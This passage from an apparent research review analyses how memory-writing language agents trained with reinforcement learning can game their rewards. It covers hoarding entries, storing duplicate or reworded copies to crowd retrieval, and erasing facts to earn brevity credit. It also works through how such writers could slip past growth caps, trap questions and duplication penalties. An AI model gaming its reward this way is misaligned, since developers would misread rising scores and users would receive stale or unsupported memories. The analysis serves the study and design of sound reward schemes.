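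Good selection can still earn a higher reward than hoarding, however. Going from 20 entries to 200 lowered p by 0.15, which is one percentage point for every 12 entries if each extra entry lowers p by the same amount. A writer that stored exactly the 40 durable facts would then have a p of about 0.93 and, because those facts cover every question, a reward of about 0.93. Training pushes a weaker writer towards hoarding because hoarding requires no judgement. An attempt that writes more covers more questions, scores above the average of its group, and becomes more likely.

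Adding an entry to the bank lowers the reward when it reduces retrieval success by a larger proportion than it increases coverage. The hoarder is already past that point because it covers all ten questions, so new entries can't increase its coverage. On the same straight-line assumption, another 162 entries would lower its reward to 0.665, the same as the selective writer's.

How soon a real system reaches that level depends on k, the number of entries the reader sees. *Memanto* (2026) describes a memory system whose LongMemEval score rose by 28.4 points when its developers raised k from 10 to 100, while better prompts added only 2.2. They conclude that a language model filters out irrelevant entries better than any retrieval structure built in advance. They tested only their own system, and a larger k gives the reader more text to process at every question. Tests on contradictory memories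 in *MemConflict* (2026) were less encouraging. Retrieving more entries exposed the right one more often, but the benefit varied widely between systems and the right entry did not necessarily rank near the top. A large k lets the writer store clutter with little penalty, and Memory-R1 leaves a lot of room for clutter because it passes 60 entries to its reader.

Short training conversations probably have a similar effect. Mem-α was trained on inputs of at most 30,000 tokens and then run on inputs of more than 400,000. A bank built from the short inputs may never grow large enough for crowding to affect the reward. Developers can check how much clutter a system tolerates by adding some. A stress test in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds three failed records of the same task after every real one, so that 75% of the bank is noise, close to the 80% in the hoarder's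 bank.

### Mem-α's reward for brevity

Wang and colleagues, who trained Mem-α, included a term for length in the reward. At each step t the writer earns

r_t = r₁ + r₂,t + β · r₃ + γ · r₄,t

r₁ is the score on the later questions. The format term r₂,t is the share of the step's memory operations that are validly formatted and execute successfully. The compression term is r₃ = 1 − (memory length / input length), so a memory half as long as the conversation scores 0.5. The content term r₄,t is the share of operations that another language model, Qwen3-32B, accepts as sensible for the type of memory they change. In the main experiments, β is 0.05. Wang and colleagues give γ as 1 in one place and 0.1 in another, and their ablation treats 0.1 as the default.

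With β at 0.05, the reward for brevity is at most 0.05, while the reward for correct answers can reach 1. The trained writer stored more, as this weighting encourages. Before training, the base model, Qwen3-4B, used the same memory tools and stored an average of 3,900 tokens across the seven validation sets, scoring 0.389. After training, it stored 7,900 tokens and scored 0.642. On SQuAD, a set of questions about encyclopaedia passages, its memory grew from 3,300 tokens to 10,100, out of an input of 10,600. The larger memory lowered the compression term there by about 0.03, while the score rose by 0.45.

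Wang and colleagues provide the most direct measurement of near-complete storage in a trained memory writer. On NLU, a set of user requests to sort into categories, the stored memory for the longer test inputs came to 142,000 tokens, compared with 134,000 in the input. On BookSum, which asks for summaries of stories, the writer kept only 2,200 tokens of about 15,600. Storing a whole list of labelled examples is also a sensible way to prepare for a classification task, so the length alone does not show gaming. Evidence about whether the memory stays up to date would help, but Wang and colleagues left out tests in which new information contradicts old because they found no realistic benchmark for them.

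*MINTEval* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests memory systems on material that keeps changing, such as Wikipedia revisions and code repositories, with an average of 86 updates per input. In the released versions of several trained memory systems, including Mem-α, an average of 76.8% of operations inserted new entries instead of updating or deleting old ones. Accuracy fell as more updates came between a fact and the question about it. Across all seven systems in the comparison, including some without a memory writer, accuracy was 47.5% on simple questions about the latest state and 21.0% on questions about an earlier state.

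A model that stores nearly everything would likely make a high share of insertions. A high share could also be reasonable here, because answering questions about earlier states requires the old versions. Lee and colleagues did not compare the trained writers with the same models before training, so their result does not establish that the reward caused the high share.

### When brevity pays for erasing

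The obvious response is to raise β, which Wang and colleagues tried in an ablation with γ fixed at 0.1. The table gives the average over all seven sets and the results for two classification sets, TREC-C (question types) and NLU. Lengths are in tokens.

| β | Average length | Average score | TREC-C length | TREC-C score | NLU length | NLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,900 | 0.630 | 3,700 | 0.605 | 5,400 | 0.629 |
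| 0.05 | 7,900 | 0.642 | 4,000 | 0.666 | 6,500 | 0.658 |
| 0.2 | 4,700 | 0.525 | 400 | 0.558 | 800 | 0.176 |
| 0.4 | 3,600 | 0.509 | 700 | 0.475 | 1,400 | 0.405 |

The compression term made no difference to the average length at 0.05. At 0.2, the writer still stored 9,800 tokens on SQuAD, nearly the whole input, but almost stopped recording the labelled examples that the classification questions depend on.

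The reward explains part of this. TREC-C inputs average 3,900 tokens. With β at 0.2, a memory of 400 tokens receives about 0.18 for compression and a memory of 4,000 tokens receives nothing. Dropping the examples lowered the score for correct answers by only about 0.11, so it raised the total reward. On NLU, dropping them gains 0.19 for compression and loses 0.48 in correct answers, so it lowers the total reward. The writer may have learned to drop examples on TREC-C and then done the same on NLU. The ablation reports one figure per setting and no error ranges, so training noise could also account for some of the drop.

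A length term gives the same reward per token for removing a greeting as for removing a fact. Removing a fact lowers the retrieval reward only if one of the questions tests that fact.

### What a short memory can no longer correct

Erasing can do harm that an ordinary question about the stored fact would not reveal. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tests whether a model can still correct a mistake after a program has compressed the conversation containing the mistake. It uses 32 arithmetic problems and 32 logic puzzles, each run three times.

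In one arithmetic problem, a customer buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, for a total of $46. The opening message falsely says the pens come to $27, so the model arrives at $55. Further turns reuse the wrong figure. A program compresses the session into a short note, and the model starts a new session with only that note and a message saying the pens subtotal is wrong and needs rechecking. The message doesn't give the right figure. Kwon counts a success only when the model's answer exactly matches the true one, so the test needs no judge.

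Kwon compared three kinds of note under the same size limit. A "lossy" note keeps the conclusion but not the list of purchases. A "source-first" note keeps the purchases instead, from which the model can recompute the conclusion. A padded note adds neutral filler to the lossy note until it is at least as long as the source-first note, to control for length. Under the strongest compression, Llama 3.1 8B and the much stronger Grok 4.3 never recovered the right total from the lossy or padded notes, but recovered it from the source-first note in 99% and 100% of trials, respectively. On the logic puzzles, where the lossy note kept a usable clue, Grok still succeeded half the time and Llama 5% of the time.

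Kwon admits that the design almost guarantees the zeros, since nobody can recompute a sum without its parts. Comparing the lossy note with an empty one is more informative. With an empty note, both models declined to answer in all 96 arithmetic trials. With the lossy note, Llama gave a confident wrong answer in 17% of trials and Grok in 57%. Of eight models, four answered wrongly more often with the lossy note than with an empty one, and the four from OpenAI and Anthropic declined either way. When the output format required a number, however, all six models tested, including those that had declined with both notes, repeated the stale total in 49% to 100% of trials. They never gave that number with an empty note.

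No model was trained to write these notes, and the scenario is artificial. Kwon also tested a more natural one, in which Llama summarized sessions of about 25 turns. Each session contained a dull but decisive rule, such as an exemption, among chatter about names and places. GPT-4o-mini then had to work out an amount from the summary. When Kwon simply asked for a summary, recovery fell from 46% to zero as the size limit tightened. When Kwon asked for whatever was needed to recompute the answer, recovery stayed between 56% and 82%, and the summaries were shorter.

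The result suggests how a compression reward used in training could make memories less useful without the reward detecting it. If the question is "How much did the order cost?", a note containing only "$46" gets full credit and is shorter than a list of purchases. A writer rewarded for both correctness and brevity would learn to keep the total and discard the list. If the customer later says that the pens actually cost $3, the total can't be corrected from the note.

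Kwon's experiments also count against keeping too much. In one, the model had to store four purchases in a note with a fixed size limit, and the purchases were mixed with decoys, items the customer had considered but not bought. When the note recorded items in order until it was full, the model recovered the right total every time with no decoys and never with eight, because the decoys had pushed out real purchases. When the note included only the purchases, decoys had almost no effect. The Mem0 system failed in a related way. Its stored memories contained, on average, 38 numbers that had never appeared in the session, and models recovered the arithmetic totals from them only about one time in ten.

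### Charging for growth

Hy-Memory's reward charges a writer for adding text without paying it to remove any. Fei and colleagues measure how much the bank grows while the writer processes one chunk, and divide that growth by the length of the chunk, both in tokens. Call the result g. Each memory framework has a lower threshold ℓ, up to which growth is free, and an upper threshold u, at which the full penalty applies. The penalty is

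x = (g − ℓ) / (u − ℓ), limited to the range from 0 to 1

penalty = (e^(3x) − 1) / (e³ − 1)

The penalty grows exponentially, so it stays small for moderate growth. It is 6% of its maximum a quarter of the way between the thresholds, 18% halfway, and 44% at three quarters. With invented thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, a chunk of 2,000 tokens that adds 600 tokens to the bank gives g = 0.3, x = 0.5 and a penalty of 0.18. Unlike Mem-α's compression term, the penalty does not directly reward erasing content to shrink the bank.

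Fei and colleagues count tokens because a writer could otherwise grow the bank by lengthening its existing entries. *Joint Optimization of Reasoning and Dual-Memory for Self-Learning Diagnostic Agent* (2026) instead penalizes the number of entries. Its agent diagnoses a sequence of medical cases, and the reward subtracts 3 × (stored cases / K), where K is a constant, to stop the agent's short-term memory from growing without control. This penalty does not limit the length of each stored case.

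The weight matters as much as the formula. For chunk t, Hy-Memory's writer receives

score = recall + 2 × outcome − 0.3 × penalty

Recall is scored from 0 to 1 on questions about what this chunk introduced. Outcome is scored on the same scale on questions that combine facts from several chunks, and credit goes to the chunks that supplied the evidence. Outcome counts double, so if storing everything raises both scores by 0.1, the writer gains 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, which exactly cancels the full penalty. Any larger improvement gives the hoarder a net gain. In the running example, the hoarder's reward was 0.135 above the selective writer's. If recall and outcome both rose by that much, the writer would gain 0.405 and lose 0.3 to the penalty.

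The cap on the penalty creates another gap, because storing more doesn't increase the penalty once growth reaches the upper threshold. Hy-Memory learns by comparing eight attempts at the same chunk. If all eight exceed the upper threshold, each receives the same 0.3 penalty, which cancels out of every advantage, so an attempt that stored half as much as the others gains nothing for storing less. The penalty can discourage a writer that is starting to hoard, but it gives one that already hoards heavily no incentive to cut back slightly. This follows from the formula, but nobody has reported it happening in training.

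Even a well-chosen penalty needs an accurate measure of the memory bank's size. Fei and colleagues describe one silent failure, met while building the system, in which a function meant to read the whole bank returned only part of it, so the entry count levelled off at a default limit. A penalty based on that count would have treated a growing bank as stable.

*CMI-Mem* scales down the reward for a whole session when the agents' memories are too long. An advantage of scaling over subtraction is that the penalty grows with the score. In the running example, a 17% cut would bring the hoarder's score of 0.80 below 0.665. The per-fact penalty in *Dual-Layer Agentic Memory with Fast Write Routing and Slow Consolidation* would remove the hoarder's 160 surplus entries, because they improve no answer, but it would also remove durable facts that no question tests.

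*Learning What to Remember* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores each step by the evidence that the retained memories cover, minus separate penalties for storage, missing evidence, fetching evidence again after discarding it, and using stale memories. Recall-only rewards omit the storage and staleness penalties, which are the ones a model would incur by storing nearly everything. Kang and colleagues do not train on this score directly, because it depends on the whole set of memories rather than on any single one. They instead train a model to predict which memories will turn out to be evidence, and the model must then choose which to keep under a fixed storage limit.

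### Trap questions

A size penalty depends only on length, so a writer could satisfy it by squeezing useless text into fewer words. Fei and colleagues therefore add trap questions, whose correct answer is that the memory holds no such record. Suppose the assistant told a user that she was doing great, and a trap question asks what encouragement the assistant gave. If the writer stored the remark, however briefly, the retriever finds it, the reader reports it and the answer counts as wrong.

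The training data contain only 8,599 traps for 57,616 chunks. Since Fei and colleagues keep at most one trap per chunk, the traps cover at most 15% of the chunks. Personal conversations in Hy-Memory's own framework have 2,769 traps for 14,519 chunks (19%), while coding sessions have 178 for 5,187 (3.4%), even though a coding agent produces a lot of output that nobody needs to remember.

The recall score averages the answers for a chunk, usually to three ordinary questions and perhaps one trap, so failing the trap lowers it by 0.25. A writer that failed every trap would lose only about 0.25 × 0.15, or 0.04, per chunk on average. Gains of a little more than 0.01 in both recall and outcome would offset this loss.

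The average probably understates the traps' influence. Greetings in different chunks resemble each other, so a writer that learns to skip the ones with traps may skip the rest. The traps also work independently of the growth penalty, so a writer that already exceeds the size limit can still lose reward for storing the wrong things. Fei and colleagues haven't tested how far the lesson spreads, and they leave ablations of the traps and the growth penalty to future work. Their trained writer averaged 55.5% over four memory frameworks, against 47.7% for the model it started from, but that gain combines the effects of two training stages and every part of the reward, so it doesn't show whether the two controls work well or do almost nothing.

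### Keeping everything on purpose

An archive would fail Hy-Memory's traps by design. If asked what encouragement the assistant gave, it would return the remark, which is the right answer for an archive. Several researchers argue that agents should keep such a complete record and focus on searching it.

The main argument for storing nearly everything is that a model has to choose what to save before it knows the question. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) acknowledges that extracted facts are easier to find than raw dialogue, but notes that extraction loses detail permanently if the system then discards the dialogue. In one example, extraction dropped the word "trans" from what a speaker had said, and no later search could have recovered it.

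An (2026), in *Fidelity Before Structure*, measured the loss from extraction by changing only the stored text in an otherwise fixed system. One version stored the conversation word for word in 512-character pieces, and the other stored facts, decisions and events extracted by GPT-4o-mini. The word-for-word store answered 43.9% of questions correctly on LoCoMo and 67.4% on LongMemEval, compared with 28.0% and 45.4% for the extracted store. Keeping both kinds of text gave 42.5% on LoCoMo, so adding the extracted text to the original did not improve accuracy. The word-for-word store cost 65% more per question, but almost the same per correct answer because it answered more questions correctly.

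However, the extracted store did better in artificial conversations where every planted fact matched one of the extractor's categories and the questions required combining several facts. It passed 81% of the tests, compared with about 25% for the raw text. Systems using raw text were also worse at recognizing questions that the conversation could not answer. A writer that stores nearly everything runs the same risk, because a large store nearly always contains something that looks relevant. None of An's systems involved a trained writer, so the comparison does not show how a writer trained to extract well would have done.

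Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, go further with GrepMem, in which a program appends every message and tool result to a plain text file. When the agent's context window fills up, the agent writes a summary and continues from it, but it can search the full file with grep, a standard tool that finds lines matching a pattern. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with this design and with four alternatives. On two tests of recalling exact records from long streams, GrepMem answered 97.4% and 95.3% correctly. Agents that relied on summaries alone, or that deleted old tool results, reached at most 20.7%.

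The advantage depends on the type of question. On questions about causes and changes in an agent's recorded actions, GrepMem scored 46.1% and the summary-only agent 45.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant, and GrepMem used 2.3 times as many tokens. On research tasks with several questions, GrepMem trailed the summary-only agent by 4.3 points before training and led it by 8.8 points afterward, partly because the summary-only agent's score fell from 45.2% to 38.1%. Yang and colleagues also note that a complete history may contain sensitive information and needs access controls and retention rules.

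Kang and colleagues object that storing every utterance is rarely practical, since it exceeds budgets, increases the computation needed for retrieval and leaves outdated memories that can mislead the model that reads them. A plain text log takes little space, so the budget objection matters less for a log than for a memory bank that a retriever must rank for every question. Forgetting also does less harm with a log, because a fact missing from the summary can still be found by searching the log.

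### Sound design or gaming

The clearest difference between GrepMem and a hoarding writer is that in GrepMem a program, rather than the trained model, keeps everything, so no reward could make the log longer or shorter. Training teaches the agent when to search and what to put in its summaries. A hoarding writer is supposed to select what to store, so its developers will read a rising reward as a sign that it selects better.

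The form of the record matters too. A log with "I live in Leeds" in March and "I've moved to York" in June preserves the order, and GrepMem returns matches chronologically, so the reader can see which statement is later. A bank that holds only undated entries for Maya's two addresses loses that order. Keeping everything is therefore sound when the record shows when each statement was made, later questions may depend on exact details, and the developers account for the resources used in searching. It is much harder to defend when a bank gives the reader a few undated entries as if they were current facts.

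The definition of gaming can separate the two cases within one trained writer. The hoarder's first 40 durable facts raise coverage and would deserve their reward in any design. Surplus entries don't deserve reward if they raise it without improving coverage, truth or currency. For example, they might trigger a lucky guess from the reader or restate a fact that the bank already holds.

Developers can also compare a trained writer with a program that stores the input unchanged. If the two score about the same, training has taught the writer little beyond keeping everything. Wang and colleagues ran a baseline like this, which stores every chunk of text and retrieves the best two for each question. On SQuAD, the baseline scored 0.762 and Mem-α scored 0.786. On HotpotQA, where Mem-α kept 8,700 of 9,700 tokens, the baseline scored slightly higher, 0.849 to 0.832. Mem-α stored nearly everything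 on both of these sets, and its selection helped little or not at all. It had learned to select on other material, such as the story summaries, where it scored 0.187 to the baseline's 0.042 while storing a seventh as much text. Across all seven sets, Mem-α led 0.642 to 0.567.

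## Storing the same thing many times

A memory bank can also grow without recording anything new. The writer can store "Andrew adopted a dog named Buddy" twice, or store it once and then add "Buddy is the dog Andrew adopted". Exact and reworded copies affect the reward differently. Duplication can also occur before any reward training, as in MEMENTO, where the model wrote identical notes back to back before its training began.

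### Exact copies

A retriever gives identical texts identical scores, so copies of an entry rank next to each other. If the entry ranks seventh and the reader receives only the top five, adding copies will not get it to the reader.

If an entry already ranks in the top five, its copies take the places below it. Suppose "Maya lives in York" ranks first for a question about her address, and the outdated "Maya lives in Leeds" ranks second. Five copies of the York entry fill the top five, so the Leeds entry no longer reaches the reader. If the old entry sometimes misled the reader, the reward goes up, even though the bank still holds the outdated address.

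Storing duplicates also makes a wrong entry harder to correct. If the bank holds five copies of the Leeds entry when Maya moves to York, the York entry may not reach the reader, and a writer that corrects one copy leaves four. *CMI-Mem* describes a trained writer with an early form of this problem. A user said that the Gold level of the Starbucks rewards scheme took 125 stars and later corrected the figure to 120. The writer, trained only on answers to questions, kept 125 in two of its four stores, and the reader answered 125.

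Exact copies could also distort the credit that each type of memory receives. *MemBuilder* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a writer that keeps several types of memory. It counts how often the retriever returns entries of each type while the reader answers, and gives the type with the highest count four times the weight in the training update. *CMI-Mem* borrows the idea and multiplies that type's reward by four. Five retrieved copies of one event count as five retrievals, so copying can make a type look like the main contributor.

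Shen and colleagues asked three graduate students to check the retrieval counts on 100 questions, and the most-retrieved type held relevant information in 95 of them. This supports the measure for ordinary memory banks, but the check did not include a writer that had learned to inflate the counts. The incentive to store duplicates follows from the formulas, though it is probably weakened by two details. *CMI-Mem* counts retrievals over a whole batch, so one attempt changes the total only a little, and MemBuilder's extra weight also magnifies the update against a bad attempt.

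### Reworded copies

Storing a reworded copy of a fact gives it another chance to match the question. If each wording has a 0.5 chance of reaching the top five results, independently of the others, then three wordings all miss with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. At least one therefore reaches the top five with probability 0.875.

Real wordings are not independent. They share names and meaning, and a question that misses one will often miss the others. As a simple model, suppose that with probability ρ all three succeed or fail together, and that otherwise they are independent. In this model ρ is also the correlation between any two copies. The chance that at least one reaches the reader is

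P = ρ × 0.5 + (1 − ρ) × 0.875

This is 0.69 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.575 at ρ = 0.8, so three strongly correlated copies add only 0.075 over a single entry.

Copies also make every entry in the bank harder to retrieve. The selective writer in the running example has 20 entries, and the retriever finds the right one 95% of the time. Storing each entry three times adds 40 entries. At the rate assumed for the hoarder, one percentage point for every 12 extra entries, each copy's chance of being retrieved falls to about 91.7%. If the copies are independent, at least one is retrieved 99.9% of the time, and the reward rises from 0.665 to 0.70. If ρ is 0.8, at least one is retrieved only 93.3% of the time, and the reward falls to 0.653. Tripling raises the reward only when ρ is below about 0.6.

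Storing copies gains the selective writer at most 0.035, because its entries were already easy to find. The hoarder could recover up to 0.20, because its needed entries reach the reader only 80% of the time. A writer that has started to hoard therefore has a stronger incentive to duplicate.

### Questions that need two facts

Answering "How many dogs has Andrew adopted?" requires the entries about both Buddy and Scout. If the memory bank holds five wordings of the Buddy entry and all of them outrank the Scout entry, the reader sees only the Buddy entries and answers "one", even though the bank contains entries for both dogs.

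Sun (2026), in *MemX*, observed this kind of crowding in a memory system for a local AI assistant. The test bank had been tripled to as many as 1,014 records, and many records about procedures followed the same template. When the system did not remove duplicates, the top five results for a question about a procedure were all variants of one topic. Sun reports that the share of expected topics among the top five then dropped, but doesn't say by how much.

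Removing duplicates did not fully solve the problem. In a harder test with deliberately similar topics, MemX placed at least one right entry in the top five for all 14 answerable questions, but its coverage of the expected topics was only 75%. The competing entries were on related subjects. *NEAR* (2026) describes the same difficulty, where records that share topics, people or events with the right evidence can outrank it.

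Whether copying pays during training depends on how many questions need two facts. Let m be their share. With ρ at 0.8, three copies raise success on single-fact questions by 0.075. Suppose they also lower success on two-fact questions from 0.5 to 0, the worst case. Copying then pays as long as

(1 − m) × 0.075 > m × 0.5

which means m below about 13%. If the copies were independent, the gain of 0.375 would keep copying profitable up to about 43%. A training set made entirely of single-fact questions would not discourage it at all. Shen and colleagues generate five questions per session, and some of them combine several sessions, which gives copying a cost.

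### Rare words lose their weight

Keyword search has a partial defence in the weight that BM25 gives to rare words. In a common version, a word that occurs in n of the bank's N entries has the weight

idf = ln( 1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) )

In a bank of 20 entries where only one mentions Buddy, the weight of "Buddy" is ln(14) = 2.64. Adding four copies of that entry means 5 of 24 entries mention Buddy, and the weight drops to 1.51. The weight of a word that appears only in one other entry rises from 2.64 to 2.81. Copying an entry that had barely reached the top five may therefore push it and all its copies out.

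The effect is weaker in a bigger bank. With 200 entries, four copies lower the weight from 4.90 to 3.62, a loss of 26% compared with 43% in the small bank. Repeating a word inside one entry doesn't lower the weight, since n counts entries and not occurrences. Embedding search doesn't penalise copies in this way, because the cosine depends only on the question and the entry being scored.

### Penalties for repeated entries

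*CMI-Mem* uses two penalties to discourage repetition. The first, with a weight of 0.3, lowers the reward when the writer adds the same content several times in one session. The second, with a weight of 0.5, applies to verbatim or near-verbatim entries from different sessions. Their stated purpose is to stop the model from "exploiting repetitive memory patterns".

That wording suggests that the researchers saw or expected this behaviour, but they report neither a count of duplicates nor a run without the penalties. Their ablations cover the retrieval design, the two main parts of the reward, the method for estimating new information, and the weight given to that information. They say that the auxiliary penalties follow MemBuilder's defaults "except where noted", but the reward formula in *MemBuilder* contains only a format check and a length penalty, so it is unclear where 0.3 and 0.5 come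 from. It is also unclear how similar two entries must be to count as near-verbatim.

The penalties also target verbatim copies, which cannot make a fact easier to find. A thorough rewording can, and a check for near-verbatim text may miss it. MemBuilder's length penalty leaves room for copies too. For every memory type except the user profile, it applies only when the writer stores more than 1.3 times as many tokens as an expert model stored for the same session.

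Another rule in *CMI-Mem* may instead encourage repetition. The writer must edit its profile of the user after every session, even one that reveals nothing new about them, so it may restate something already there.

In one case study, the writer trained only on answers stored a generic "fundraising strategy for charity cycling event" three times in nearly the same words. Asked how much the user had raised for charity, the system answered $1,750 when the correct total was $3,750. The researchers blame generic how-to entries for burying the separate amounts. It isn't clear whether the duplication penalties applied in that run. If they did, they failed to prevent the three near-copies. There is also no untrained writer for comparison, so we can't tell whether the reward caused them.

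### Paying for new information

The other approach is to reward an entry for what it adds to the bank. The main proposal in *CMI-Mem* estimates conditional mutual information, which here is how much information a new entry provides about the current session beyond what the stored entries already provide.

The calculation starts with embeddings. The training program turns the session, the new entry and a handful of stored entries into vectors of length 1, choosing the stored entries that are most recent or most similar. It then removes from the session's vector whatever the stored entries already account for:

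r_C = e_C − Mᵀ (M Mᵀ + λI)⁻¹ M e_C

Here e_C is the session's vector, the rows of M are the stored entries' vectors, and λ = 0.0001 keeps the calculation stable when stored entries resemble each other. The leftover r_C, called a residual, stands for the part of the session that the bank doesn't cover yet. The same formula applied to the new entry gives r_new, the part of the entry that is not already in the bank. The estimate is the cosine between the two residuals:

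s = (r_C · r_new) / ( |r_C| |r_new| )

Negative values become 0. If the writer replaces or updates an entry, the program subtracts the old text's estimate from the new one's. It then converts the estimate into a score that peaks at a moderate value:

band(s) = exp( −(s − 0.35)² / (2 × 0.15²) )

Finally, the reward is 0.3 × band(s) plus 0.7 × the share of the session's questions that the reader answers correctly.

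An exact copy of a stored entry has almost no residual and gets an estimate near 0. Its band score is 0.07, while an entry with an estimate of 0.35 scores 1, so storing the copy instead lowers the writer's reward by up to 0.28. An entry with an estimate above 0.7 scores even lower than the copy. This is odd because such an entry closely matches what is new in the session, but estimates that high may be rare in practice.

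This test misses copies made within one session. The program compares every new entry with the bank as it stood before the session, so two identical new entries get the same estimate. It then averages the scores of the new entries. If two entries have band scores of 1.0 and 0.2, the average is 0.6, and adding two more copies of the first raises it to 0.8. This may be why the researchers needed a separate penalty for repetition within a session.

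### A small change can look like news

Another weakness of the estimate is that a tiny residual can score as well as a large one, because cosine similarity ignores length. This follows from the formula, but *CMI-Mem* does not report it.

Take a bank with one stored entry, whose vector is m. Any new entry can be written as

e_new = √(1 − ε²) · m + ε · u

where u is a vector of length 1 at right angles to m, and ε is the size of the part that m doesn't cover. Removing m leaves ε · u, apart from a trace due to λ. The cosine then divides by the length of this residual, ε, so ε cancels and the estimate is simply the cosine between r_C and u. It no longer depends on how much of the entry is new.

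Some numbers show what that means. Let the stored entry be (1, 0, 0) and the session (0.8, 0.6, 0), so the session's residual is (0, 0.6, 0). Compare three new entries:

| New entry | Vector | Cosine with the stored entry | Length of its residual | Estimate s | Band score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real news | (0.6, 0.28, 0.75) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Slight rewording | (0.995, 0.035, 0.094) | 0.995 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
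| Exact copy | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | about 0.0001 | about 0.0001 | 0.07 |

The reworded entry receives the same reward as the new information. *CMI-Mem* switches to a plain cosine when the bank has fewer than two entries, but a second stored entry at right angles to all of these vectors would leave the numbers unchanged.

A rewording would be rewarded only if it moved the entry's embedding towards the session's, for example by picking up the session's topic words. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, so a small change in a random direction would give an estimate near 0. A writer that has just read the session could easily make a rewarded change by accident, and training would then reinforce it. The penalty for near-verbatim entries might catch such a rewording, depending on its threshold. Multiplying the estimate by the length of the entry's residual would separate the news from the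 rewording, giving 0.28 for the news and 0.035 for the rewording, but the target band would then need a new centre.

The trained writers provide little evidence about duplication either way. Banks built under the combined reward held 636 entries on average, compared with 671 under the question reward alone. Entries about procedures fell from 140 to 83 and entries about events rose from 284 to 319, but these counts don't measure duplication. In one case study, the writer trained with the combined reward recorded the same train ride on 3 March twice. The case studies compare a combined-reward checkpoint after 20 training steps with a question-only checkpoint after 50, so training length may explain some of the differences.

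### Accuracy with the fact and without it

The rule in *Dual-Layer Agentic Memory with Fast Write Routing and Slow Consolidation* rewards storing a fact based on the answers it improves, minus a storage penalty. Applied to the memory bank's current contents, the rule would discourage duplicates, because a second copy changes no answers but still incurs the penalty.

The published version measures whether the model needs a fact without consulting the memory bank. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B about 30 differently worded questions for each of 201,352 facts. The model answered each question once from its own knowledge and once with the fact placed in front of the question. The small networks that decide what to store also receive only features of the incoming fact, so they can't tell whether the bank already holds it. The benchmark introduces each fact exactly once per episode, so it never tests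 how the system handles repeated facts.

Measuring a memory's value after it is stored creates the opposite problem. If the bank holds two copies of a fact, deleting either one alone changes no answers, so both look worthless. A program that deleted both on that evidence would lose the fact.

Behnam (2026) argues in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* that a developer also cannot reliably work out the values of entries from past retrievals. Suppose a log records which entries the retriever supplied in each episode and whether the agent succeeded. If two entries always appear together, raising the value of one and lowering the other's by the same amount fits the log equally well, so the developer can learn only their sum. Exact copies are close to this case because they are separated only when the cutoff at k falls between them. Behnam links the problem to the undeserved credit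 that Yang and colleagues found in records retrieved beside useful ones.

Even less can be learned about entries' values when every episode retrieves the same number of entries, k. With k = 5, adding 0.1 to every entry's value and subtracting 0.5 from the baseline changes no prediction. Behnam proves that no entry's value can be determined when k is fixed, however long the log. None of the values was determined in any of 55 configurations of 14 standard benchmarks.

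Behnam's remedy, LEDGER, merges entries with identical retrieval histories, varies how many entries the retriever returns and sometimes includes relevant entries that it has rarely retrieved. On a shared HotpotQA bank, LEDGER raised the share of entries with a determined value from 0.1% to 79.7% but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. On LoCoMo, accuracy rose by 2.7 points. A simpler option during training is to have the reader answer the same questions with and without the new entry, which requires running it twice.

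### Removing copies

A program can also delete duplicates, whatever the reward. *MemRefine* (2026) does this in an existing memory bank. It picks the most similar pair of entries that it hasn't judged yet and asks a language model whether one is redundant, the two are complementary, or they are distinct. It then deletes one, merges them or keeps both, and repeats until the bank meets its storage limit. None of the three categories clearly fits a correction. "Maya lives in Leeds" and "Maya lives in York" are neither redundant nor unrelated, and merging them is only safe if the merged entry records which is current.

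Other systems leave the bank unchanged and filter what the reader sees. MemX keeps only the best-scoring of several identical texts. It also returns at most one entry for each combination of memory type and tags. This removes template variants but could cause the failure it is meant to prevent. If the Buddy and Scout entries have the same type and tags, the reader will see only one of them.

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) uses a similarity threshold instead. When two candidates have a cosine similarity of 0.93 or more, the system keeps the one with higher priority. Two sentences that differ only in the name of a city may well exceed that threshold, so the filter could discard a correction along with the copies.

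The order of removing duplicates and cutting the list also matters. *ENGRAM* (2025) searches three stores separately, takes the top results from each, removes duplicates from the combined list and then cuts it to 25. This handles one fact recorded in several stores, but copies within one store can still push other entries out of that store's top results before duplicates are removed. Removing duplicates from the full ranking before any cut would avoid this.

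When the retriever removes duplicates during training, storing exact copies no longer increases the reward. Close rewordings are removed too, but they added little reward because they were mostly retrieved for the same questions. The copies that increase the reward most are worded differently enough to match different questions, and these are the most likely to pass the filter. Some of them should pass, because they help the retriever find the memory.

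### When repetition does no harm

Copies matter less when the reader sees many entries. Memory-R1 gives the reader 60 entries, so three wordings of one fact leave 57 places for others. Similar entries can even improve retrieval. *NEAR* compares each record with its neighbours to find what distinguishes it, and this raised average retrieval scores with nine embedding models on eight benchmarks. But those neighbours are records on related subjects, so the result is only weak evidence about copies.

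Overlap between versions of a fact is often deliberate. When an event or fact changes, MemBuilder's update operation adds a new dated entry that refers to the old one. In one example, a user who made coffee in a French press describes a new pour-over routine. The memory-writing model overwrote the old method after imitation training alone, but after reinforcement learning it kept the old entry and added the new one, labelled as the second and current version. The system can therefore still answer questions about how the user used to make coffee. Because the two entries share much of their wording, a filter that treated them as duplicates would erase that history.

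Another MemBuilder example is harder to defend. A user says she has been enjoying impressionist art and just saw Monet's water lilies at a museum. The trained writer stored her interest, then added a second entry describing the paintings and giving their location, the Musée de l'Orangerie in Paris, which she never mentioned. Shen and colleagues present the extra entry as more complete, although their design excludes common knowledge from this store. The second entry overlaps with the first, competes with it for a place in the top ten, and adds nothing about the user.

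## Wording entries to match expected queries

A model that could predict a question's wording would not need reworded copies of a fact, because it could store the fact once in words that rank high in retrieval. This behaviour, called query matching, is harmless while the entry keeps its meaning, and it often helps the user. It becomes a problem when the wording that ranks best is less accurate than what the conversation supports.

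Researchers have measured in detail how wording affects ranking, but their experiments used fixed documents and no memory writer. The claim that a trained writer would exploit these effects is inferred from how the reward works.

### Repeating a word and adding one

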